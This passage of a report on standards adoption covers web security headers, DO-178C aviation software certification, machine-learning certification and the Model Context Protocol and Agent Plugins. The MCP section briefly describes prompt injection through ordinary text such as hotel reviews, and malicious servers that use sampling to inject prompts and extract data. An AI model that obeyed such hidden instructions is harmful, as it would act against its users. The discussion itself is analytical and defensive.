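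*Trusted Types*, a newer protection, requires even more work because a site's scripts must check text before inserting it into a page, which usually means changing the scripts. Helme found the setting that enforces it on only 318 sites. According to Web platform features explorer's *February 2026 release notes* (2026), Trusted Types had become available across the major browsers only four months before his crawl, so its use may still grow. The Almanac found one Trusted Types policy in 12.1% of the CSP headers on mobile pages, always with the same Android-related reporting address, and could not explain it. A single company's component, used on many sites, would produce this pattern.

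A large supplier can have that effect. Helme found that 285,620 sites have browsers report failed connections, far more than have a CSP. Nearly all of them do so because Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, turns the reports on by default. Many of the sites' operators have probably never heard of the feature. Old settings persist in a similar way, and 163,114 sites still send a header for a script filter that browsers have removed. Cloudflare can turn on connection reports without knowing a site's code, but it could not do the same with a strict script policy, because every page whose scripts lacked a nonce would stop working properly.

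## Aviation software: a detailed safety standard that is followed

DO-178C is the standard that aviation regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada use to judge software for civil aircraft. It sets as many as 71 objectives and requires evidence for each. Manufacturers follow it, though they have complained about the cost. RTCA, an American standards body for aviation, published it in December 2011 together with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls the same text ED-12C. The previous edition, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades, according to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*.

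DO-178C is formally voluntary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts other methods, but a company that chooses DO-178C must follow it "in all applicable respects", according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows alternatives, but its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires them to make the software equally safe, and the agency has to approve them for each product. A manufacturer that invents its own method would therefore have to persuade a regulator that it is as good as one the regulator already knows.

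### Objectives and evidence

An objective in DO-178C is a result that the developer has to demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The standard lets the developer choose the method. One company may hold line-by-line reviews and keep signed records, while another uses an analysis tool. Each company writes its method into a plan, which it then has to follow. The regulator or its representatives inspect the work at several stages. Companies new to aviation find the standard difficult because it gives them no ready-made list of activities, and consultants make a living training them.

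Some objectives also require *independence*, meaning the person who checks the work cannot be the person who produced it. If Anna writes the code for a fuel gauge, Ben can review it, and the records must show that he did.

The standard focuses on how people develop and check software because nobody can directly measure whether software is as reliable as regulators require. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so testing alone cannot show that software meets this requirement.

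### Five levels

Not all software on an aircraft needs this much work. Before applying DO-178C, the manufacturer carries out a safety assessment to find out what could happen if the software failed. The worst effect determines the software's level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
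| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that struggles to fly | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Each level is in effect a profile, because it fixes which objectives apply. The largest increase is from D to C, which adds 36 objectives, mostly because the developer must examine the detailed design and the code as well as the finished program's behaviour. Moving from C to A adds only nine objectives, but raises the number that need an independent checker from 5 to 30.

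In aviation, the hazard determines which parts of the standard apply, and the regulator can reject the manufacturer's assessment of that hazard, whereas OSI vendors could pick the options that suited their products. A company can still save work by keeping software functions separate. If the software that displays a passenger's film cannot affect anything else on the aircraft, it can stay at level E.

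By the earlier arithmetic, a developer with a 99% chance of meeting each objective would meet all 71 only 49% of the time if failures were independent. Aviation avoids this problem because a developer gets more than one attempt. If a reviewer finds a missing test record, the aircraft is delayed until the developer supplies it.

### One requirement from text to test

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. If it deploys in the air, the pilots may lose control, as happened to a Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, when all 223 people on board died. Suppose a manufacturer assigns the software that controls a reverser to level A. One of its requirements might be:

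*The software shall allow the reverser to deploy only when the pilot has selected reverse thrust and the aircraft is on the ground.*

A programmer can't code "on the ground" directly. The engineers therefore write a more detailed requirement, which counts the aircraft as on the ground if a sensor on either the left or the right main wheels detects weight. The programmer turns this into one line, in which `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or":

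```
deploy_allowed = reverse_selected && (left_loaded || right_loaded);
```

DO-178C requires a documented link, or *trace*, between each of these steps. The line of code is linked to the detailed requirement, which is linked to the original one. Both requirements are also linked to their tests and the results. A reviewer can use these links to check that each requirement has code that fulfils it, and that each line of code has a requirement, since code without one might do something nobody intended.

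Testers then write test cases from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. This is *structural coverage*, and the standard demands more of it at higher levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement, so a single test would cover this line. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough here:

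| Test | Reverse selected | Left wheels loaded | Right wheels loaded | Deployment allowed |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in the pilot's selection, tests 1 and 3 only in the left sensor, and tests 2 and 3 only in the right sensor. In each pair the outcome changes.

The extra tests matter if the programmer reads the right-hand sensor backwards, treating "no weight" as "weight". Tests 1 and 4 would still pass, and they satisfy level B because they produce both outcomes of the decision. Test 3 would fail, because the faulty code allows the reverser to deploy when both sets of wheels are off the ground.

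A decision with three conditions has eight possible combinations, so MC/DC saves only four tests. With ten conditions, there are 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough. Level A also requires the developer to verify any machine instructions added by the compiler that do not correspond to the source code.

All four tests would pass even though the design has a weakness. If the left sensor sticks in the "loaded" position, a pilot can engage reverse thrust in the air. The code does what the detailed requirement specifies, and the traces are complete. DO-178C requires developers to send design decisions like "either wheel" back to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment, who have to notice the danger themselves.

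### Why manufacturers follow it

A manufacturer that skips DO-178C without an accepted alternative can earn almost nothing from its product, because airlines cannot fly an aircraft with unapproved software. Unlike in the implementer's decision described earlier, the benefit of complying doesn't depend on how many others support the standard. Compliance is therefore profitable as long as it costs less than the product will earn.

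Regulators can also check compliance. Airbus and Boeing build most of the world's large airliners, and although they have many suppliers, regulators know who is applying for certification and can inspect their records. No authority could do this for the hundreds of thousands of website operators who set their own security policies, and no one made sure that US agencies used the OSI products they bought under GOSIP.

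Long product lives help spread the cost. Boeing has delivered versions of the 737 since 1967, and an avionics supplier may sell the same unit for decades. However, an expensive approval process gives manufacturers a reason to keep modifying an old design.

Compliance is high partly because of selection, since the approved products exclude any whose makers could not afford approval. Nobody knows how many useful devices the industry has gone without as a result. In the United States, owners of home-built aircraft can install electronics that no regulator has approved to DO-178C, so some makers can sell their products without that approval.

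Much of the evidence on cost concerns MC/DC and comes from the time of DO-178B. *A practical approach to modified condition/decision coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen, 2001) reports an industry survey in which many developers considered the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. The paper attributes some of the difficulty to a lack of information. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) wrote *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* to help developers with the requirement. The tutorial's four authors came from NASA, Boeing, the avionics maker Rockwell Collins and the FAA, so the regulator helped to explain its requirement.

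The survey recorded what developers believed, which may differ from what they spent. When engineers applied MC/DC to the control software of the HETE-2 satellite, it took about 40% of their testing time. They found it not much harder than the next weaker measure, and it revealed errors that the weaker measure could not have found. One satellite is limited evidence, but the result suggests that the requirement is time-consuming and useful.

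### Does it make aircraft safer?

Aviation software has a good safety record, but that record does not show how much DO-178C contributed. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that would mean. Both worked at NASA, and Holloway has spent years setting out the reasoning behind DO-178C, so the doubt does not come from people hostile to the standard.

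DO-178C's effect on safety is hard to measure because almost every airliner has gone through the same process, which leaves no comparison group. Airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and regular maintenance, and investigators study every serious accident. A company that keeps good records for DO-178C may also employ careful engineers who would have written good software without it. Independent review and MC/DC plausibly prevent some accidents, since both find errors, but nobody can say how many of the 71 objectives justify their cost.

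### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A function called MCAS, which relied on only one such sensor at a time, then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended activation in a simulator without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause it. A false reading also set off several other warnings, so the crews had far more to deal with than Boeing's test pilots. The House of Representatives' transportation committee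 reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

Indonesian investigators found that the "major" rating allowed Boeing to analyse less rigorously which failures could trigger MCAS. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found that Boeing had not fully updated its certification documents to reflect such changes and had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in those documents.

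None of these reviews attributed the nose-down commands to a coding error. MCAS did what its requirements specified, just as the reverser software would if a wheel sensor stuck. DO-178C can establish that software matches its requirements, but the hazard classification comes from the safety assessment, and even perfect DO-178C records will not correct a wrong classification.

A separate software error did reach the airlines. An alert was supposed to tell pilots on every 737 MAX when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but it worked only on those with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and decided to leave the fix for a later update. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in the first crash. The error did not cause the nose-down commands, but the process missed a kind of error it is supposed to be good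 at catching.

Defenders of the software standard can reply that the decisive mistakes happened elsewhere. Engineers assess hazards under separate standards for whole aircraft systems, ARP4754A and ARP4761, before they apply DO-178C. Oversight was also weak, because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The House committee found that this created conflicts of interest and that some of these employees had not passed important concerns on to the FAA. In December 2020 Congress restricted delegation for critical systems until the FAA itself has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

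This reply convincingly defends DO-178C, but not the approval system as a whole. Because the FAA could block a sale, Boeing had a strong reason to produce the required evidence, but less reason to question an assumption when doing so would have made certification harder. The FAA also depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed. Outside auditors of AI developers would have the same problem.

### Why machine learning does not fit

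DO-178C assumes that people write down what software should do and then write code that does it. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from examples. To build a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, for instance, engineers train a network on labelled images, adjusting its numerical weights until its answers match the labels closely enough. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain which parts of the usual method fail for neural networks. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in getting such systems approved.

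One problem is that engineers cannot trace an individual neural network weight to the requirement to detect gliders, the way they can trace the line of reverser code to its requirement. The requirements are also incomplete, because much of the intended behaviour is contained only in the training images.

Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the result means very little. Ordinary code has branches that run only under certain conditions, so a coverage report shows which branches the tests missed. In a neural network, every neuron takes part to some degree in processing every input. One photograph of an empty sky could therefore produce 100% coverage without showing whether the network can detect anything.

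Other parts of DO-178C are easier to apply to neural networks. In the applications regulators are considering first, the network does not change after installation, and engineers can apply DO-178C to the software that runs it. They also have to check that the installed network behaves like the trained one, because the aircraft's computer is usually less powerful than the training system.

To fill the gap, EASA has developed *learning assurance*, which shifts much of the checking to the data. Applicants have to show that their images cover the conditions in which the system will operate, test the trained network on images it has not seen, and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs. If the traffic detector finds the aircraft in all of 10,000 independent test images, the result supports, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of no more than about 3 in 10,000 (the limit is roughly 3 divided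 by the number of tests). Showing a miss rate of no more than one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion tests without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to images similar to those in the test, and a sensor fault or unusual weather might produce different ones.

### The state of the new standards in 2026

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides, gives June 2026 as the publication target. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

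The first edition will cover only networks that engineers train in advance on labelled data, which excludes systems that keep learning in flight. It also stops at level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA would initially refuse machine learning in items at those levels. Grading by severity therefore lets regulators start with less dangerous uses while keeping neural networks out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

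EASA is also writing its own rules. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that it had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's latest draft guidance, from June 2026, extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations without a human present.

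The FAA has started from individual products. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The FAA made no concessions for the network being only a small part of a larger system.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has also objected that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, then show that the installed system meets them. This seems reasonable for a neural network, since an orderly training process can still produce a model that fails on unfamiliar images. But direct tests can support only modest claims about rare failures,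 so regulators will probably need evidence about the development process as well.

PilotEye, a more demanding product, was still awaiting approval when AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported on it in October 2025. It uses machine learning to spot birds, gliders and parachutes, and its makers were seeking FAA and EASA certification at the same time. It works alongside existing traffic-avoidance equipment, so pilots would not have to rely on it alone.

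## Protocols for AI agents: the Model Context Protocol and Agent Plugins

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, uses other software to carry out tasks such as searching a database or editing files. Developers have written standards for connecting agents to that software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, has one feature that nearly every application supports and several that most leave out. Agent Plugins, published in July 2026, is a much smaller standard, but few plugins conformed to it two months later.

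### How MCP works

Without a shared protocol, the makers of five AI applications who each wanted to use ten services would have to write 50 connections. With MCP they need only 15 pieces of software, one for each application and one for each service. The program that makes a service available is an MCP *server*, and the application that uses it is a *client*. (Strictly, the client is the component inside the application that talks to a server, but MCP's own list of clients uses the word for the whole application.)

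Suppose a hotel chain runs an MCP server for its booking system. The client asks the server which functions it offers and passes the answer to the language model. When a user wants a room in Lisbon, the model picks a function and the client sends the server a request. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_rooms",
            "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon", "nights": 2}}}
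```

The server searches its database and returns the free rooms, which the model then describes to the user. In MCP, functions like this are called *tools*. The protocol has six other main features:

- *Resources* are data that the client can read, such as the hotel's cancellation rules.
- *Prompts* are ready-made instructions for the model, such as a template for planning a weekend trip.
- *Sampling* lets the server borrow the client's model, for example to summarise 200 guest reviews.
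- *Roots* tell the server which folders on the user's computer it should work in.
- *Elicitation* lets the server ask the user a question, such as whether they need parking.
- *Logging* lets the server send the client a record of events, such as a failed search.

### What applications support

The project's official list, Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, contained 113 applications on 25 May 2026:

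| Feature | Applications | Share of 113 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tools | 113 | 100% |
| Resources | 47 | 41.6% |
| Prompts | 43 | 38.1% |
| Sampling | 17 | 15.0% |
| Elicitation | 16 | 14.2% |
| Roots | 9 | 8.0% |

One entry for resources and two for sampling are only partial. The list does not track logging. Forty-seven applications have entries only for tools.

The community maintains the list, and application makers can add or correct their own entries, so the figures are untested reports. Some entries are inconsistent. The MCPBundles entry, for instance, describes a feature that is missing from its list of supported features. The count also gives a hobby project the same weight as ChatGPT. Only nine applications support roots, but they include Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's VS Code, which are among the best-known programming tools. Roots may therefore reach more users than sampling.

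Support for the rarer features is concentrated in a few applications. If support for sampling, elicitation and roots were independent, the expected number of applications with all three, out of 113, would be about 0.2 (0.150 × 0.142 × 0.080 × 113). Five applications have all three, and they all support resources and prompts too. A few makers seem to implement nearly everything, while many implement only tools.

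This makes sampling risky for server developers to rely on. A hotel server that needs it to summarise reviews would not work fully in 85% of the listed applications. Anthropic's own Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Claude.ai are not listed as supporting it.

### Why the maintainers deprecated three features

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated roots, sampling and logging in proposal SEP-2577, starting with the revision dated 28 July 2026. They explained that core contributors had identified these as the features with the "weakest adoption-to-complexity ratio", and that keeping such features in the core made work for every client and server.

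The maintainers gave different reasons for each feature. Few clients had implemented roots, and servers were free to ignore them, so a client could not rely on them to keep a server out of a folder. A server can get the same information from its settings or from the details of a tool request. Sampling had been available since November 2024, but few clients supported it, and the maintainers partly blamed its complexity. Servers can call a model company's API directly instead. Logging duplicated established tools such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software.

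The client list only partly supports the complexity explanation. Roots are the simplest of the three client features in the table, since the client mainly has to supply a list of folders, yet they have the least support. Sampling requires far more work, but almost twice as many clients support it. For roots, low benefit seems to explain the weak support better than the work required. The proposal contains no usage figure for logging, so the maintainers must have judged its adoption by other means.

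Low adoption alone was not enough to get a feature deprecated. Elicitation has one fewer supporter than sampling, but the maintainers kept it and, in the same revision, redesigned it so that a server can request input from the user without holding a connection open. They probably kept it because a server in the middle of a task has no equally good way to get that input, whereas roots, sampling and logging all have substitutes outside the protocol.

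The maintainers also considered turning the three features into extensions, which are optional additions with their own specifications. They decided against it because many clients and servers already contained the features. MCP requires software to behave as if an extension did not exist unless the other side offers it, and adding this logic to existing code for several versions of the protocol would have been complicated and error-prone.

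The revision added to MCP as well as removing parts of it. In May, Model Context Protocol (2026) described it as the largest since launch. It removes the opening handshake and the session that tied a client to one copy of a server, so any copy can answer any request. This makes servers easier to run across many machines. But the revision also adds required request headers and stricter login checks, and it breaks compatibility with existing software.

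### The cost of an approval step

In SEP-2577, the maintainers wrote that sampling was hard to implement because it involved getting human approval, choosing a model, handling security and letting the model use tools while it answers the server.

In the hotel example, the server sends the reviews and its instructions to the client. The client should show them to the user and, if the user agrees, have its model write the summary. The client's maker therefore has to build an approval screen and decide what happens if the user never responds. The maker also has to guard against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the model in ordinary text, such as a hotel review.

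Approval adds to the work of building a feature, and a maker can avoid that work by leaving the feature out. Suppose sampling is worth four weeks of a programmer's time to a maker and would take three weeks to build without approval or five weeks with it. A maker who follows the standard won't build sampling. The proposal doesn't specify how much of the work of building sampling came from approval, so nobody can tell how many makers were in this position.

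Users without sampling are not exposed to its risks, but whether they are safer overall depends on what servers do instead. Under the replacement the maintainers recommend, the hotel's server sends the reviews to a model company through its own account, and the user never sees the request. This hardly matters for public reviews, but if the server handles someone's medical letters, the user loses a chance to stop them from going to another company.

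The maintainers expect security to be better on balance without sampling, which gives a server a way to inject prompts and extract data through the client. This is plausible for malicious servers, although they can still send text to the model in their tool results. It is less clear that users of honest servers benefit, since the same work continues where they cannot see it.

### Approval of tool calls

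An MCP client without tools would be of little use, so developers cannot leave tools out to avoid the burden of approving tool calls. But according to Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, the protocol does not prescribe an approval mechanism for these calls, so each application's developers decide how much control to give the user.

The researchers searched GitHub for applications that use MCP servers, discarded very small or little-noticed projects, and kept 1,723. They first read the code of 50 applications to work out the categories, then had a language model classify the rest. When they checked 30 of its classifications by hand, 96.5% of the labels were right.

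In the study, 37.2% of applications require the user's approval before a tool runs, 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance, and 90.8% keep a log. One application in five has neither approval nor an on/off control, so the model can run any connected tool.

The open-source chat program NextChat, for example, passes the model's request straight to the tool and logs it. ChatMCP, a similar program, opens a window where the user must allow or cancel the call. In the hotel example, a ChatMCP user could stop the model from booking the wrong room, while a NextChat user could only find the booking in the log afterwards.

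The missing approval step matters more when a tool can change something. A user's approval is probably worth the interruption before a payment, though it would be tedious for every weather lookup. Majeed and colleagues cite an analysis of 177,436 MCP tools in which tools that act on the outside world grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

The 37.2% figure is not weighted by how many people use each application, and commercial products may differ. About a fifth of the sample is tools for developers who build or test AI systems and who may not want to approve each call. Some applications with an approval step also let the user allow a tool permanently, which makes later calls as automatic as in NextChat. Still, the study shows that hundreds of developers were willing to build human approval for tools, which their users need. They did so far more often than the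 makers on the official list supported sampling.

### Removing features without usage data

Before 2026, MCP had no general rules for retiring a feature. The maintainers added a way to send several requests in one batch in March 2025 and removed it that June, without a deprecation period. They had also deprecated an older method of connecting to remote servers, but never said when they would remove it. Companies with large MCP systems complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

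The Model Context Protocol's proposal SEP-2596 now sets out how maintainers can deprecate a feature. They can do so if something has replaced it, if it poses a risk that they cannot fix in place, or if too few people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. They must explain why and tell implementers what to use instead. The feature must then remain in the protocol for at least 12 months after the release of the revision that deprecates it. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if attackers are exploiting a flaw that cannot be fixed in place, or if someone has published a security warning about such a flaw.

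Once the period ends, the maintainers decide whether to remove a feature when they prepare a new revision, after checking that any recommended replacement still exists. They do not need another formal proposal, although they had announced in May that they would. If the 28 July revision came out on schedule, they could drop sampling only in a revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

The maintainers acknowledged a gap in these rules, since the project "has no shared telemetry today" to measure how often people use a feature. They rely instead on the judgement of those who maintain the *software development kits* (SDKs), the code libraries for building clients and servers. Browser makers can count the pages that use an old feature before removing it, but MCP's maintainers have no comparable figure for sampling, and a company may depend on it in a private system that is not publicly listed.

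The official SDKs must mark deprecated features, so programmers see a notice when they use one. But 18.9% of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied use their own code to communicate with servers. The developers of those applications will learn that a feature has been removed only if they read the project's notices or something stops working.

Experience with older connection methods suggests that some implementers will be slow to react. A client can start a server as a program on the user's computer and exchange text with it directly, a method called stdio. For remote servers, early versions of MCP used HTTP with Server-Sent Events (SSE), which keeps a connection open so that the server can send messages at any time. Streamable HTTP later replaced this method.

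*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 entries from six online catalogues of MCP software. The researchers discarded more than half as duplicates, placeholders or abandoned projects, which left 8,060 servers and 341 clients. Of the clients, 56.9% used SSE and 38.1% used stdio. The researchers concluded that SSE was becoming the de facto standard, around the time MCP's maintainers were trying to retire it.

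That comparison has two weaknesses. Streamable HTTP can also use Server-Sent Events, so some of the clients counted under SSE may already have switched. Majeed and colleagues say the same study found that stdio was dominant, which contradicts the study's own summary. The figures do show that MCP's maintainers can learn little from public catalogues, in which most entries were not usable projects.

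### Agent Plugins, a deliberately small standard

A plugin adds abilities to a coding agent, a program that reads and edits software for a developer. The plugin may contain settings for MCP servers and *skills*, which are instruction files the agent loads for a particular kind of task. Until recently, every maker of a coding agent had its own rules for arranging these files, so a plugin for Claude Code did not necessarily work in Cursor or GitHub Copilot.

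Agent Plugins 1.0.0, published on 24 July 2026, defines one arrangement for all of them. A plugin is a folder with a short description file called `plugin.json` at the top level. Skills go in a subfolder named `skills`, and the settings for MCP servers go in their own file. The description file can be as short as this:

```
{
  "$schema": "(address of the standard's rules file)",
  "name": "trip-helper"
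}
```

The first line identifies the version of the standard. Authors can add a version number, a description, a licence and a few other details. The standard covers only skills and MCP servers. It leaves out other common plugin parts, such as commands and sub-agents, because they differ too much between products.

*Packaged, But Not Portable* (Sahu, 2026) tested how many plugins follow these rules. Sahu, who works at Microsoft, searched GitHub for projects that might contain plugins, then examined each project's complete file list, and found 68,072 plugins in 30,655 projects. Only 6.2% of the plugins passed an automatic check against the official rules.

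Most of the others failed because they lacked the `$schema` line. A client that follows the standard must refuse to load a plugin without it. If every description file had the correct line, 96.6% would pass the loading rules. Sahu concludes that most plugins are already structurally compatible, and that the obstacle is mainly a lack of awareness and suitable tools.

The remaining work is larger than this suggests. Only 19.7% of the plugins have a description file at the top level, where the standard requires it. The rest usually keep it in a folder for one company's agent. For more than 50,000 of the plugins that would pass with the added line, the author would also have to move or copy the file, which is still a small job.

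### Fields that clients ignore

The standard treats unknown entries in the description file differently from a missing `$schema` line. A client must ignore them and load the plugin anyway. Sahu counted 27,291 plugins that would load in this way after the `$schema` fix, and gives their share as 40.2%. (By the study's other totals it would be 41.5%, so the base of the percentage is unclear.)

Sahu considers this worse than rejection because the plugin author's information disappears without anyone being told. But the study quotes the rule that a client must report each field it ignores, so the loss is silent only if clients break that rule. Often little is lost, because the most common extra entries list the plugin's skills and MCP servers, which the client will find anyway if they are in the right places. The loss matters more when an author declares that a plugin needs another plugin, because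 the standard has no way to express this.

The official place for extra information is a section called `extensions`, but only 1.9% of description files use it, while 43% have forbidden entries at the top level. Developers either did not know about the section or saw no reason to use it. An extension mechanism keeps a standard small only if implementers find it, and FHIR's designers at least made theirs central to how people used the standard.

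### Conformance before and after publication

Plugins in newer projects conform far more often:

| Projects containing the plugins | Plugins | Conforming |
|---|---:|---:|
| Created before 24 July 2026 | 55,881 | 3.2% |
| Created after that date | 12,191 | 19.9% |
| Updated since that date | 45,796 | 9.3% |
| Updated in the last 30 days of the study | 38,331 | 10.4% |

Sahu interprets the figures as a sign that adoption is accelerating. However, part of the difference is unavoidable, because about 22,000 plugins belong to projects last updated before the standard was published, and these could hardly have followed it. The groups in the table also overlap, so they are not independent evidence of a trend.

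The comparison is fairer without the projects that nobody has updated since July. Based on the table, about 33,600 plugins are in older projects that have been updated since then. Even if this group included every conforming plugin from before publication, only about 5% of it would conform, compared with 19.9% of plugins in new projects. Authors who start a plugin now are much more likely to follow the standard than those who already have a working one.

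One of the study's searches targeted files that declare the new standard, which may have raised the overall share. The study is a preprint by a single author and covers only public projects on GitHub. A project's creation date does not show when someone wrote the plugin inside it. The low level of conformance is probably real despite these limits, but two months is too short to tell whether the standard will succeed. Thaler and Aboba advised waiting at least five years.

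### What the small standard left out

Agent Plugins is a useful test of simplicity because its requirements take so little effort to meet that effort can explain little of the low conformance. Sahu points out that no agent requires conformance, no tool reports it, and a conforming description gives an agent no more information than any other. An author whose plugin already works in Claude Code therefore has almost no expected benefit to weigh in the implementer's decision described earlier.

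The figures fit this explanation. Among plugins with files for exactly one company's agent, 2.0% conform. The share is 9.7% for plugins that support two or more companies' agents, whose developers have more use for a common format, and 23.2% for plugins with no company-specific folder.

Some plugin authors support several agents by keeping a separate description file for each. Sahu sampled 3,998 plugins with more than one such file and found that the copies differed in 95.6% of them. In 7.3%, even the plugin's name differed. These authors would benefit from a single file if the agents they care about accept it.

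Agent Plugins also stays small by leaving the hard problem of conflicting skill names to the makers of agents. If a developer installs two plugins that both contain a skill called `code-reviewer`, one agent might use whichever it finds first, while another might add the plugin's name to each skill so that both remain available. The same pair of plugins can therefore behave differently in different agents.

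Sahu found that 81% of the plugins with named skills or similar parts share at least one name with another plugin, and 74% share one with a plugin from a different owner. The name `code-reviewer` appears in plugins from 300 owners.

These percentages describe tens of thousands of plugins, but a developer installs only a handful. If 300 of the 31,901 plugins with named parts contained `code-reviewer`, about one in 11,000 random pairs of plugins would share that name. But developers don't choose plugins at random, and someone who reviews a lot of code may well try several plugins for it. The study does not measure how often users run into name clashes.

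The group that maintains the standard had considered a shared rule but declined it because it "would be too much of an imposition" on the makers of agents. Leaving it out saved those makers work but left authors and users to deal with any clashes. Sahu proposes adding the missing rules in version 1.1, along with a way for plugins to declare what they contain and which other plugins they need. That would enlarge the standard to solve a problem its users may actually have, much as LDAP and FHIR grew after people started using them.

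### Do coding agents make long standards cheaper to implement?

The coding agents that use these plugins could change how much work it takes to implement any standard. An agent can read hundreds of pages and write a first version of the code much faster than a programmer could. If that code is reliable, long standards should become less of a burden.

*Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026) describes an experiment relevant to part of this question. The pilot used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as implementers, and the main experiment used panels of two and three language models. No human programmers took part, so the results do not show how much labour the models would save.

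The models had to convert programs written for Oracle's database to run on PostgreSQL, a free alternative. The researchers, from the software company EPAM Systems, wrote a specification for the task. It has 18 documents and about 62,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The researchers gave the models the same 75 conversion tasks with and without the specification and ran the converted programs on a real PostgreSQL database. To compare data, they used a separate set of 20 programs and checked the output against a live Oracle system.

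| Result | Without specification | With full specification |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code that PostgreSQL accepts, two models | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| Code that PostgreSQL accepts, three models | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Decisions on which two models agree | 83.2% | 79.7% |
| Decisions on which three models agree | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Data checks that match Oracle | 19 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

The specification clearly helped the models write code that runs, but it did not make their decisions match more often or their data more correct. Most of their decisions already matched without it, presumably because the models had learned the same common practices. On the set of 20 programs, about 97% of the converted code loaded, but only two to six programs behaved exactly like the originals.

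A company that implemented a standard this way would get code that looks finished but would still have to check whether it is correct. The researchers could check by comparing against a working Oracle system. Most implementers of a new standard have no such reference, so they depend on good tests. MCP's maintainers recently adopted a rule that helps by requiring a matching test in the project's test suite before a technical proposal can become final.

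Tests also helped the models directly. When Grynets and colleagues showed them PostgreSQL's error messages and let them try again, errors fell from 85 to 46, at a cost of three cents. Improving the specification cost 41 cents in model use and did not produce the results the researchers had predicted.

### Following the rules in a long document

The models often ignored rules that were in the specification. The researchers took one rule about text parameters and changed only its position:

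| Position of the rule | Parameters that follow it |
|---|---:|
| Absent | 19% |
| In a paragraph at the end | 23% |
| In the main table | 42% |
| In both places | 34% |

Even in the best position, the models followed the rule less than half the time. The improvement came almost entirely from one model; the other followed the rule in at most 6% of cases, wherever the rule appeared. Across repeats of identical runs, the difference between having and not having a specification typically shifted by 14.4 percentage points, so the exact ranking of the positions is uncertain.

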